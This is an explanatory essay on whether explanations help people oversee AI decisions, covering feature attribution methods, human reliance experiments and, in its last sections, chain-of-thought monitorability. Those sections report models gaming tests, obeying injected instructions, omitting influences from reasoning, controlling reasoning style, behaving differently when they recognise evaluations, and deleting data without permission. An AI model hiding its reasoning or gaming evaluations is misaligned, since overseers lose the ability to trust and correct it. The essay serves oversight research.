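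Counterfactuals are faithful in a narrow way that is easy to verify, since anyone with access can run the altered file and see whether it passes. Attributions don't support the same use, although people often read them as if they did, for instance by concluding from a large credit for debt that less debt would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference is unsafe for any method that is complete and linear, a class that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. (A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input's credit depends only on its own effect.)

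The proof constructs pairs of models. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, it always contains two models in which an input gets the same credit, but raising that input near the applicant raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. The models can also differ near the baseline, far from the applicant, in whatever way makes the credits match. Someone who sees only the credit can't tell which model they have, so they have no guarantee of guessing the input's effect better than a coin toss would.

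A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They drew 20 cases from each dataset and shifted individual inputs by up to 10% of their range to see how the networks responded. Then they checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change, and whether they identified the inputs to which a network was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data can end up quite simple, which, if true, also supports Rudin's argument.

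SHAP divides up a difference from a baseline. Its mathematics can fairly be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to predict the effect of a small change, but people use it for that purpose. Recent evidence from a different setting is only slightly more favourable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studied features inside a language model and found that SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.28 with measured effects, while its directions had no significant correlation.

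Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it many times to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided its output can't change too abruptly. A computer that scores loan applications can easily do that many runs.

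### When explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which holds seven facts about each criminal defendant along with a predicted risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 facts each. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression,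 a simple model based on a weighted sum. Some methods agreed closely in some cases. For example, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 on images divided into large patches. When the researchers asked practitioners how they settled disagreements between methods, 86% of the answers described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong. The two Shapley calculations above disagree, but both are right because they make different comparisons. An overseer would want to see the methods tested against known answers, as Katakam (2026) does in *AGOP-IxG*. He generated artificial data with 20 inputs, of which only five or six determined the correct answer, trained networks on it, and checked how well each method recovered the true order of importance. Where the inputs' effects added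 up, the average rank correlation was 0.64 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Where the inputs acted in combination, it fell to 0.47 for SHAP and 0.23 for LIME. In that harder task, about half of SHAP's credit and 63% of LIME's went to inputs that were pure noise.

One reason to be careful with these figures is that Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, was promoting his own method, which came out ahead on most measures. He also judged explanations against the rule that generated the data, but a network that has memorised its training examples may have used some of the noise. An explanation that credits the noise would then be faithful to the network, though wrong about the task. Partly to avoid this problem, he counted only the cases that the networks got right. That makes sense for a benchmark, but it leaves out the cases where the model is wrong, which is when an overseer most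 needs a faithful explanation. Confidence scores wouldn't have identified those cases easily, since the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was about 94%.

Even the measures of faithfulness conflict. Shanklin and colleagues compare two common ones. Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when someone removes the inputs that an explanation lists. Sufficiency is how much of the score remains when someone keeps only those inputs. In the model f = x₁ × x₂, where removing an input sets it to zero, an explanation that lists only the gap in income does perfectly on comprehensiveness, because removing the gap lowers the output from 1 to 0, but fails completely on sufficiency, because keeping only the gap also gives 0. Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures like these can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

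They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete description. A list of inputs might be meant to show that the result depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and someone has to decide which before testing it. This seems right, and it means that a software company advertising faithful explanations has told the bank very little unless it names the test. For an officer who wonders whether the income gap caused the refusal, the removal test is more relevant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sensibly adds that the altered inputs in such a test should be of a kind the model has been trained to handle.

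### What each method can tell an overseer about one case

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Points table or short tree | Exactly which facts led to the result | Whether the rule suits this person |
| LIME | Which facts the score appears to depend on for very similar applicants, if the fit is good | Effects of combinations, and anything outside the chosen list of facts |
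| Shapley values | How each fact contributes to the difference from a stated reference applicant | Whether changing a fact would change the result |
| Saliency map | Which parts of an image the score responded to, if the method passes the randomisation tests | What the model took those parts to be |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have reversed the result, which anyone with access to the model can confirm | How the original score came about, and which other changes would also have worked |

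A list from LIME or SHAP is best treated as a lead for the translator's officer to check. If "three months without income" is at the top, the officer can set that entry to zero, rerun the network and see whether the score reaches 60. If it does, the refusal depended on that entry, and the translator's bank statements will show whether it describes her fairly. The test takes a few seconds, but the officer can run it only if the software company has provided a way to change an input and rerun the model.

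If the score stays below 60, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may also use her average monthly income or her lowest bank balance. Both carry much of the same information as the gap, and the officer has not changed them. To rule out the gap as the cause, the officer would have to identify all the related inputs and change them together.

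## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

An officer who can rerun the network on an altered file can test an explanation. Most people get something simpler, such as a list of factors or a highlighted image, and have to decide how much weight to give it. Researchers have run many experiments on what people do with these explanations, and their conclusions depend heavily on whether they counted all correct decisions or only the system's mistakes that people caught.

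### Overall accuracy and caught mistakes

Suppose the bank's system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers look at every decision and can overturn it. Because each decision is a yes or a no, overturning a wrong decision makes it right, and overturning a right one makes it wrong. The bank has one group of reviewers who see only the decisions and another who also see explanations, with these invented results:

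| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overturned (out of 100) | 40 | 30 |
| Right decisions overturned (out of 900) | 45 | 9 |
| Errors remaining | 60 + 45 = 105 | 70 + 9 = 79 |
| Final accuracy | 89.5% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the system | 91.5% | 96.1% |

With explanations, the total number of errors falls by a quarter, but reviewers catch ten fewer of the system's mistakes. The whole improvement comes from reviewers overriding fewer correct decisions. Other figures that a bank might track would also look better. For example, the share of overrides that corrected a mistake rises from 47% (40 of 85) to 77% (30 of 39), so an auditor who checked only the overridden files would conclude that the reviewers had become better at their job.

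Whether the explanations are worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed mistake does c times as much harm as a wrongful override, the total harm is 60c + 45 without explanations and 70c + 9 with them, so the explanations increase total harm when c is above 3.6. They would probably do so in a system that reads scans, where missing a tumour is far worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan.

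*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual names for these outcomes. Overreliance is failing to correct a wrong output, and underreliance is failing to accept a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and correcting wrong ones. In the example, overreliance rises from 60% to 70% of the wrong outputs, while underreliance falls from 5% to 1% of the right ones.

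These rates are based on how each decision turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and distinguishes it from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the system was a sensible policy given what the person could know. An officer might follow a system that is right on 98% of similar files, see nothing odd in this one, and let a wrongful refusal through. That is a failure by the outcome-graded measure but not by the strategy-graded one. The strategy-graded measure is fairer to the officer, but the bank needs the outcome-graded one to know how many applicants its oversight protects.

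### Explanations compared with confidence scores

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI systems were usually much more accurate than the participants in earlier studies that credited explanations with improving decisions. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI did so 87% of the time, and people with the AI's help reached 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even a persuasive explanation they haven't examined.

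Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the other groups also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation was usually produced by LIME, which highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the law questions, one of the researchers condensed or wrote short arguments for the possible answers.

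On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not a significant difference, and explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the law questions, the averages combined opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented bank.

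The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw explanations did 5% better than people who saw only confidence scores. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to distrust it. They could learn this because the software told them after every answer whether they were right, which is feedback a loan officer rarely gets.

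For the reviews, the researchers also tried replacing LIME's highlights with convincing phrases that one of them had picked by hand, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. Yet 70% of participants who saw those phrases on the beer reviews rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. A provider that surveys its users about explanations may therefore get good ratings for a feature that doesn't help them catch more errors.

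### Making people think before they see the advice

These results may occur because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, instead of examining each explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether a small obstacle would make people think harder. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where a "cognitive forcing function" interrupts quick judgement, for example by making a doctor rule out an alternative diagnosis.

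The 199 participants looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave estimates of how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so that ingredient was missing from the list on the screen. Participants could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photo.

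When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who saw its suggestion and explanation picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without any AI. Across all the meals, though, the AI's help raised accuracy from 42% to 56%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would see that the AI helped but miss that people rarely caught its mistakes.

Other participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. These groups picked the right ingredient on 27% of the meals that the AI got wrong, which recovers a little under half of the loss. They accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw everything at once. Their overall accuracy was about the same, at 57%. Results didn't differ significantly between the three obstacles, so the experiment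 gives no evidence that answering first works better than waiting.

The experiment shows that wrong advice with an explanation can badly damage people's judgement. It doesn't show how much of the damage the explanation caused, because no group saw suggestions without explanations. Participants found the versions with obstacles more complex, and they tended to do better on wrong suggestions with the designs they trusted and liked less. On the full task of choosing both ingredients when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11%, while others went from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be chance. A bank that added such a step could expect complaints from its officers, and the officers who most needed help might benefit least.

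### Clinicians and misleading models

Online workers have little at stake and little expertise, so professionals might use explanations better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read short accounts of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked without AI on two cases and with a model's predictions on six. In three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also received heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

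| AI support | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps should have revealed the models' bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Yet heatmaps reduced the 11-point loss caused by the biased models by only about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). That interval includes both a modest benefit and a slight harm, so the experiment doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless, but it does make it unlikely that they can undo a loss of that size.

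A clinician who sees the spine highlighted on a heatmap has to infer that the model is estimating the patient's age, and then that it is using age instead of evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In this experiment the explanation contained the necessary cue, so clinicians failed either to read it correctly or to act on it.

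Smaller medical studies give similar results but often can't show whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, which was not a significant further gain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so better accuracy in that study can show that explanations persuade people to accept good advice, but not whether they help people reject bad advice.

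### Explanations from a language model

Language models can give written reasons for an answer, which might be easier to check than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists and GPT-4, released in 2023. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group had no AI support. The other groups received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation that led to a single diagnosis.

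Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step explanations, and in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases with plain diagnoses, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. They therefore rejected wrong advice about equally often in both formats. Step-by-step explanations had a clearer advantage when the model was right. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time with these explanations, compared with 81% to 90% with plain diagnoses.

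The model itself was also more accurate when it wrote out its steps, getting 80% of cases right instead of 75%. The advantage of step-by-step explanations remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong. The model made only four mistakes across the 20 cases in the step-by-step format, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference in how often doctors caught them.

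The list of five diagnoses had the worst effect on error-catching. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% of the time if its justification was sound and 80% of the time if it wasn't. The list's effect seems to conflict with the results of Bansal and colleagues, who found some signs that showing the case for a second answer reduced overreliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses not on it. If that is right, showing alternatives is more likely to help when they come with an argument against the system's answer than when they only extend a list.

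### What pooled results can show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which used different tasks and displays. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation or showed its confidence made no significant difference to either comparison.

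Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to whether people or the AI are better at a given task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments they discuss, the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On bird photos, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

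This is bad news for oversight of systems that outperform their overseers, but the result about explanations is less conclusive than it sounds. The analysis pooled overall performance, which can stay the same when people accept more right answers but reject fewer wrong ones. It also compared experiments that differed in many ways besides explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to test whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI than others.

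*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Its 420 papers overlap very little with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were significantly larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

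That is the most favourable pooled result so far for explanations, but it is weak evidence that they help people catch errors. The gains were also larger when the AI was better than the people, and an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow a better system would produce the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, did not correct for the number they made, and checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

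### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They use this idea to explain why explanations so often fail and to predict when they should succeed. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photo of a meal saves little effort if the AI lists an estimate for every ingredient, because judging those estimates is just as hard. People then accept the answer or ignore the AI.

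Five studies with 731 participants tested whether explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers. Participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested an exit. Finding the way out of a large maze is hard, but it is easy to check whether a suggested route runs into a wall. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. As the mazes got harder, people who received explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that came with hard mazes.

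The researchers varied the effort directly, which makes this better evidence than claiming afterward that a failed explanation must have been too hard to check. The result also fits the other experiments reasonably well. Highlighting words in a short beer review saves a reader almost no time, and a heatmap leaves most of the medical reasoning to the doctor.

The arithmetic for a loan officer is similar. If one refusal in fifty is wrong and a full check takes ten minutes, the officer spends over eight hours, on average, to find each mistake. If the screen links "three months without income" to the relevant bank statements and a check takes 30 seconds, the time falls to 25 minutes. Few officers would do the ten-minute check unless a manager ordered it, but many might do the 30-second one.

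But the officer can only check what the bank statements record. Fok and Weld argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer, and that for most tasks no explanation method makes this easy. People can check whether a route through a maze works, but no document shows whether the translator will repay. An explanation can therefore help catch a wrong or misread fact, but a bad forecast based on correct facts may still look reasonable.

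### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

Evidence from real use is rarer, partly because organisations seldom know which outputs were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies an exception, a software fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which cases to investigate, and the tool gives them a risk score for each case. For a time, the fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so the screen sometimes showed a different score from the one the model should have produced.

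The tool changed the screeners' decisions, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is what oversight is supposed to achieve, and it differs sharply from the result of the meal experiment.

The screeners probably succeeded because they heard the caller's account and could look up county records about the family, so they could notice when a low score didn't fit a worrying history. The study can't confirm this because it didn't randomly assign some screeners to work without those records. It also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from the one the model would produce when working as intended. Screeners who notice a corrupted score might still miss a mistake in the model itself, such as consistently overestimating the risk in poor families, especially if they overestimate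 that risk too.

### Confidence scores, experience and time

The screeners' success suggests that independent evidence may protect people better than an explanation of how the model works. Organisations have other options, each with some support and some obvious limits.

Confidence scores are easy to provide and can help an organisation decide which AI outputs to check. In the two review tasks, Bansal and colleagues first adjusted the AI's confidence scores to match how often it was right, then split each set of 50 reviews at the median score. The less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes, so someone with time to check only 25 reviews could have seen nearly all of them. The eighth mistake had a high confidence score, which would have made it more convincing.

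People who know that an AI's answer is doubtful may still not know the right one. When Bansal and colleagues added the case for the other answer to low-confidence predictions, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant benefit from adding a confidence figure to explanations when the AI's confidence was low. Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which files an officer should spend time on than as another number on the screen. A language model's output could also include the reason for its uncertainty, such as a conflict between two sources, which would at least give the overseer something specific to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) aims to compare explanations of uncertainty with the usual kind, which argue for the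 model's verdict, in a fact-checking task.

Asking officers to judge the file before they see the score keeps their view independent, but it may make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors considerably before they had formed a hypothesis, but very little afterwards. In the meal experiment, however, people who faced an obstacle did just as well overall. A bank would have to find out which result applies to its own officers.

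Professional experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI product. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Scepticism about the system doesn't necessarily help. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts rated a system's advice as poorer than non-experts did, but made about as many errors when the advice was wrong.

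Professional experience is different from training on a particular system's failures. Dratsch and colleagues made the system's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, and the radiologists then trusted it too much. A bank could instead start its officers on known failures, which the EDPS wants training to include. But these experiments don't show how long any extra caution would last once officers had seen hundreds of correct decisions.

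The experiments probably differ most from an ordinary job in workload. Participants in the review and meal experiments typically worked for about 15 minutes, with AI that was wrong in 16% to 25% of cases. An officer may handle 200 files in a seven-hour day, or about two minutes per file, and meet only a few mistakes. If the bank used confidence scores to select 25 files for a ten-minute check, nearly a minute would remain for each of the others. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement, but it would make checking possible, which an explanation cannot do if the officer has no time to read it.

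### Policies that assume people can do this

Drawing on evidence of this kind, the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies assign them. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because the assurance that a person will catch errors makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, and the agency and the vendor can then shift the blame to the official who failed to stop it.

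Most of the experiments support the first part of his argument, although "can't" is a little too strong. The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, and the child-welfare screeners recognised at least some faulty scores. People seem able to catch mistakes when they know the subject and have evidence of their own. They are much less reliable when the system is better than they are at the task, or when its explanation is their only evidence. A policy that requires only a person and an explanation doesn't distinguish between these situations.

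Green's second point holds even if people catch some mistakes. If officers catch 30 mistakes in 100, the bank still has to decide whether it can accept the other 70, and having an officer involved may discourage anyone from raising that question. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A lender following this principle would measure how many wrong refusals its officers catch, with and without explanations, before relying on the officers as a safeguard.

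## Can people oversee language models and agents by reading their reasoning or their internals?

In most experiments on explanations, people judged one output at a time, such as a diagnosis or a rating. A language model produces its output by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. An agent is a system in which a language model also takes actions, such as opening files or sending messages, and chooses each one based on the results of earlier ones. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring network with an agent that reads an applicant's documents, asks for missing ones, writes an assessment and emails the decision. To process the translator's file, the agent might take 40 actions and write 3,000 words.

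Methods that explain a single prediction fit this system poorly. Shapley values divide up one number, but the agent makes thousands of predictions, each of which depends on everything it has read and written so far. If a program traces the word "refuse" back to the text before it, it may attribute the word mostly to the agent's own previous sentence, "Her income is unstable." This is accurate but useless to an officer who wants to know what led to that sentence. Counterfactuals are hard to interpret because, if the officer changes one payment and reruns the agent, it may open other documents and ask other questions. Developers also usually let language models pick tokens partly at random, so the result might have changed even if the payment had not. Only repeated runs of both versions would show whether the payment mattered. The mistake may also have occurred much earlier, for example at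 the sixth action, when the agent opened the statements of an account that the translator had closed.

Researchers have looked for substitutes in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and in the computations inside the model.

### Reasoning text as working memory

Developers train recent language models to write a chain of thought, often a long one, before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies, institutes and universities, argue in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the model may need this text to reach its answer, so the text can be more than a commentary.

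Their argument rests on how the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, processes text. It passes each token through a fixed series of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results when a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow. For example, to average a year of the translator's irregular payments, a model might have to write down running totals. Korbak and colleagues call this a necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity, where the model tends to write its reasoning down but could manage without it.

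An overseer can rely more on a model's need to write out its reasoning than on its habit of doing so, since new training could easily change the habit. But this need arises only in long calculations. A model may make a snap judgement that freelancers are unreliable without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

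### Planted hints

Researchers often test reasoning text by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* describes one version from 2025. The experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence like "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a randomly chosen option that differs from the model's first answer. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints and counted how often models acknowledged using them. Korbak and colleagues cite that work as part of the evidence that reasoning text is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answers.

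*Lie to Me* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which researchers cut short or paraphrase a model's written reasoning, or insert a mistake into it, and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after they corrupt a crucial step, the written steps probably weren't producing the answer. Results vary with the model and the task. One study that *Lie to Me* cites found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

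*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the hint test can mislead, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Its experiments used small and medium-sized models, so they don't show how often either happens in the largest ones.

The dispute matters less to an overseer than it might seem. Suppose a branch manager has left a note in the translator's file, "probably one to refuse", and the note changes the agent's decision. The agent's reasoning discusses her irregular income but doesn't mention the note. Someone could defend that reasoning as incomplete rather than false, but the officer still lacks the one fact that would justify setting the recommendation aside.

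Many researchers nonetheless treat reasoning text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher among papers on medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). These two samples are small, but in both fields a person might act on the text.

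### Useful but incomplete

Korbak and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning is incomplete but argue that it can still inform a reader. Models that exploit a flaw in a test, or obey an instruction an attacker has placed on a website, have often written this plainly in their reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Automated monitors that read the reasoning have caught misbehaviour that monitors that checked only the model's actions missed. On this view, the property to measure is monitorability, or how well a reader can infer particular facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It differs from faithfulness because reasoning can describe some of the steps truthfully and still omit the fact the reader needs.

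Monitorability is harder to measure than to define. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade the text for legibility and coverage, roughly whether a person can follow it and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. This is inexpensive and would expose reasoning that has turned into gibberish or shrunk to a few words. But the refusal that rested on the manager's note could get full marks without mentioning the note, because its reasoning would be easy to follow and irregular income could be enough to reach a refusal. A planted hint would better expose that kind of omission.

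Korbak and colleagues also warn that developers could lose monitorability through ordinary engineering decisions. Training that rewards only correct answers does not specifically encourage a model to keep its reasoning in readable English. Training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning may teach the model to produce it while reaching its decisions in some other way. New designs might let models do long calculations internally without writing anything down.

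Showing users the reasoning would let them report problems, but it could make oversight harder, because developers would then have legal and reputational reasons to train the text to look safe. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether to show it. If the bank's provider polished the reasoning for the loan officer's benefit, it might become less informative about the agent.

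### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

Some of this decline has already happened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol monitored Astra. Astra performed a task, and Sol answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and Sol had to judge whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. In others, Sol had to identify the steps Astra took or judge whether Astra had cheated on a coding problem. The score combines the share of positive cases that the monitor caught with the share of negative cases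 that it cleared. If the two shares are multiplied, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| The task and the reasoning | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| The task, actions and answers, but no reasoning | Higher |
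| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the top row occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, and more often wrote none or almost none. A few differences remained even when the reasoning was long. In a test about patients' opinions on health questions, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, which is slightly reassuring for a doctor who sees only the answer.

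Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. Fewer tasks now require Astra to write out its reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity, so monitors depend more on its tendency to write it out anyway, which they call propensity.

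OpenAI also measured how often Astra could follow instructions about the style of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, while solving a problem. A model that can't do this is less likely to be able to disguise its reasoning. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The cause of the jump is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and quite confident that changes in the model's design don't account for the jump. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts were still alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes anything. They worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying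 the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

OpenAI released Astra partly because it misbehaved less in other tests. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, and 73 of Sol's. Some of the difference may be because a less monitorable model gets fewer flags, but serious misbehaviour of this kind usually involves a visible action, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised the test, since its reasoning referred to being in an evaluation in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. On tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, Astra still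 had about 57% fewer serious flags.

### When another model reads the reasoning

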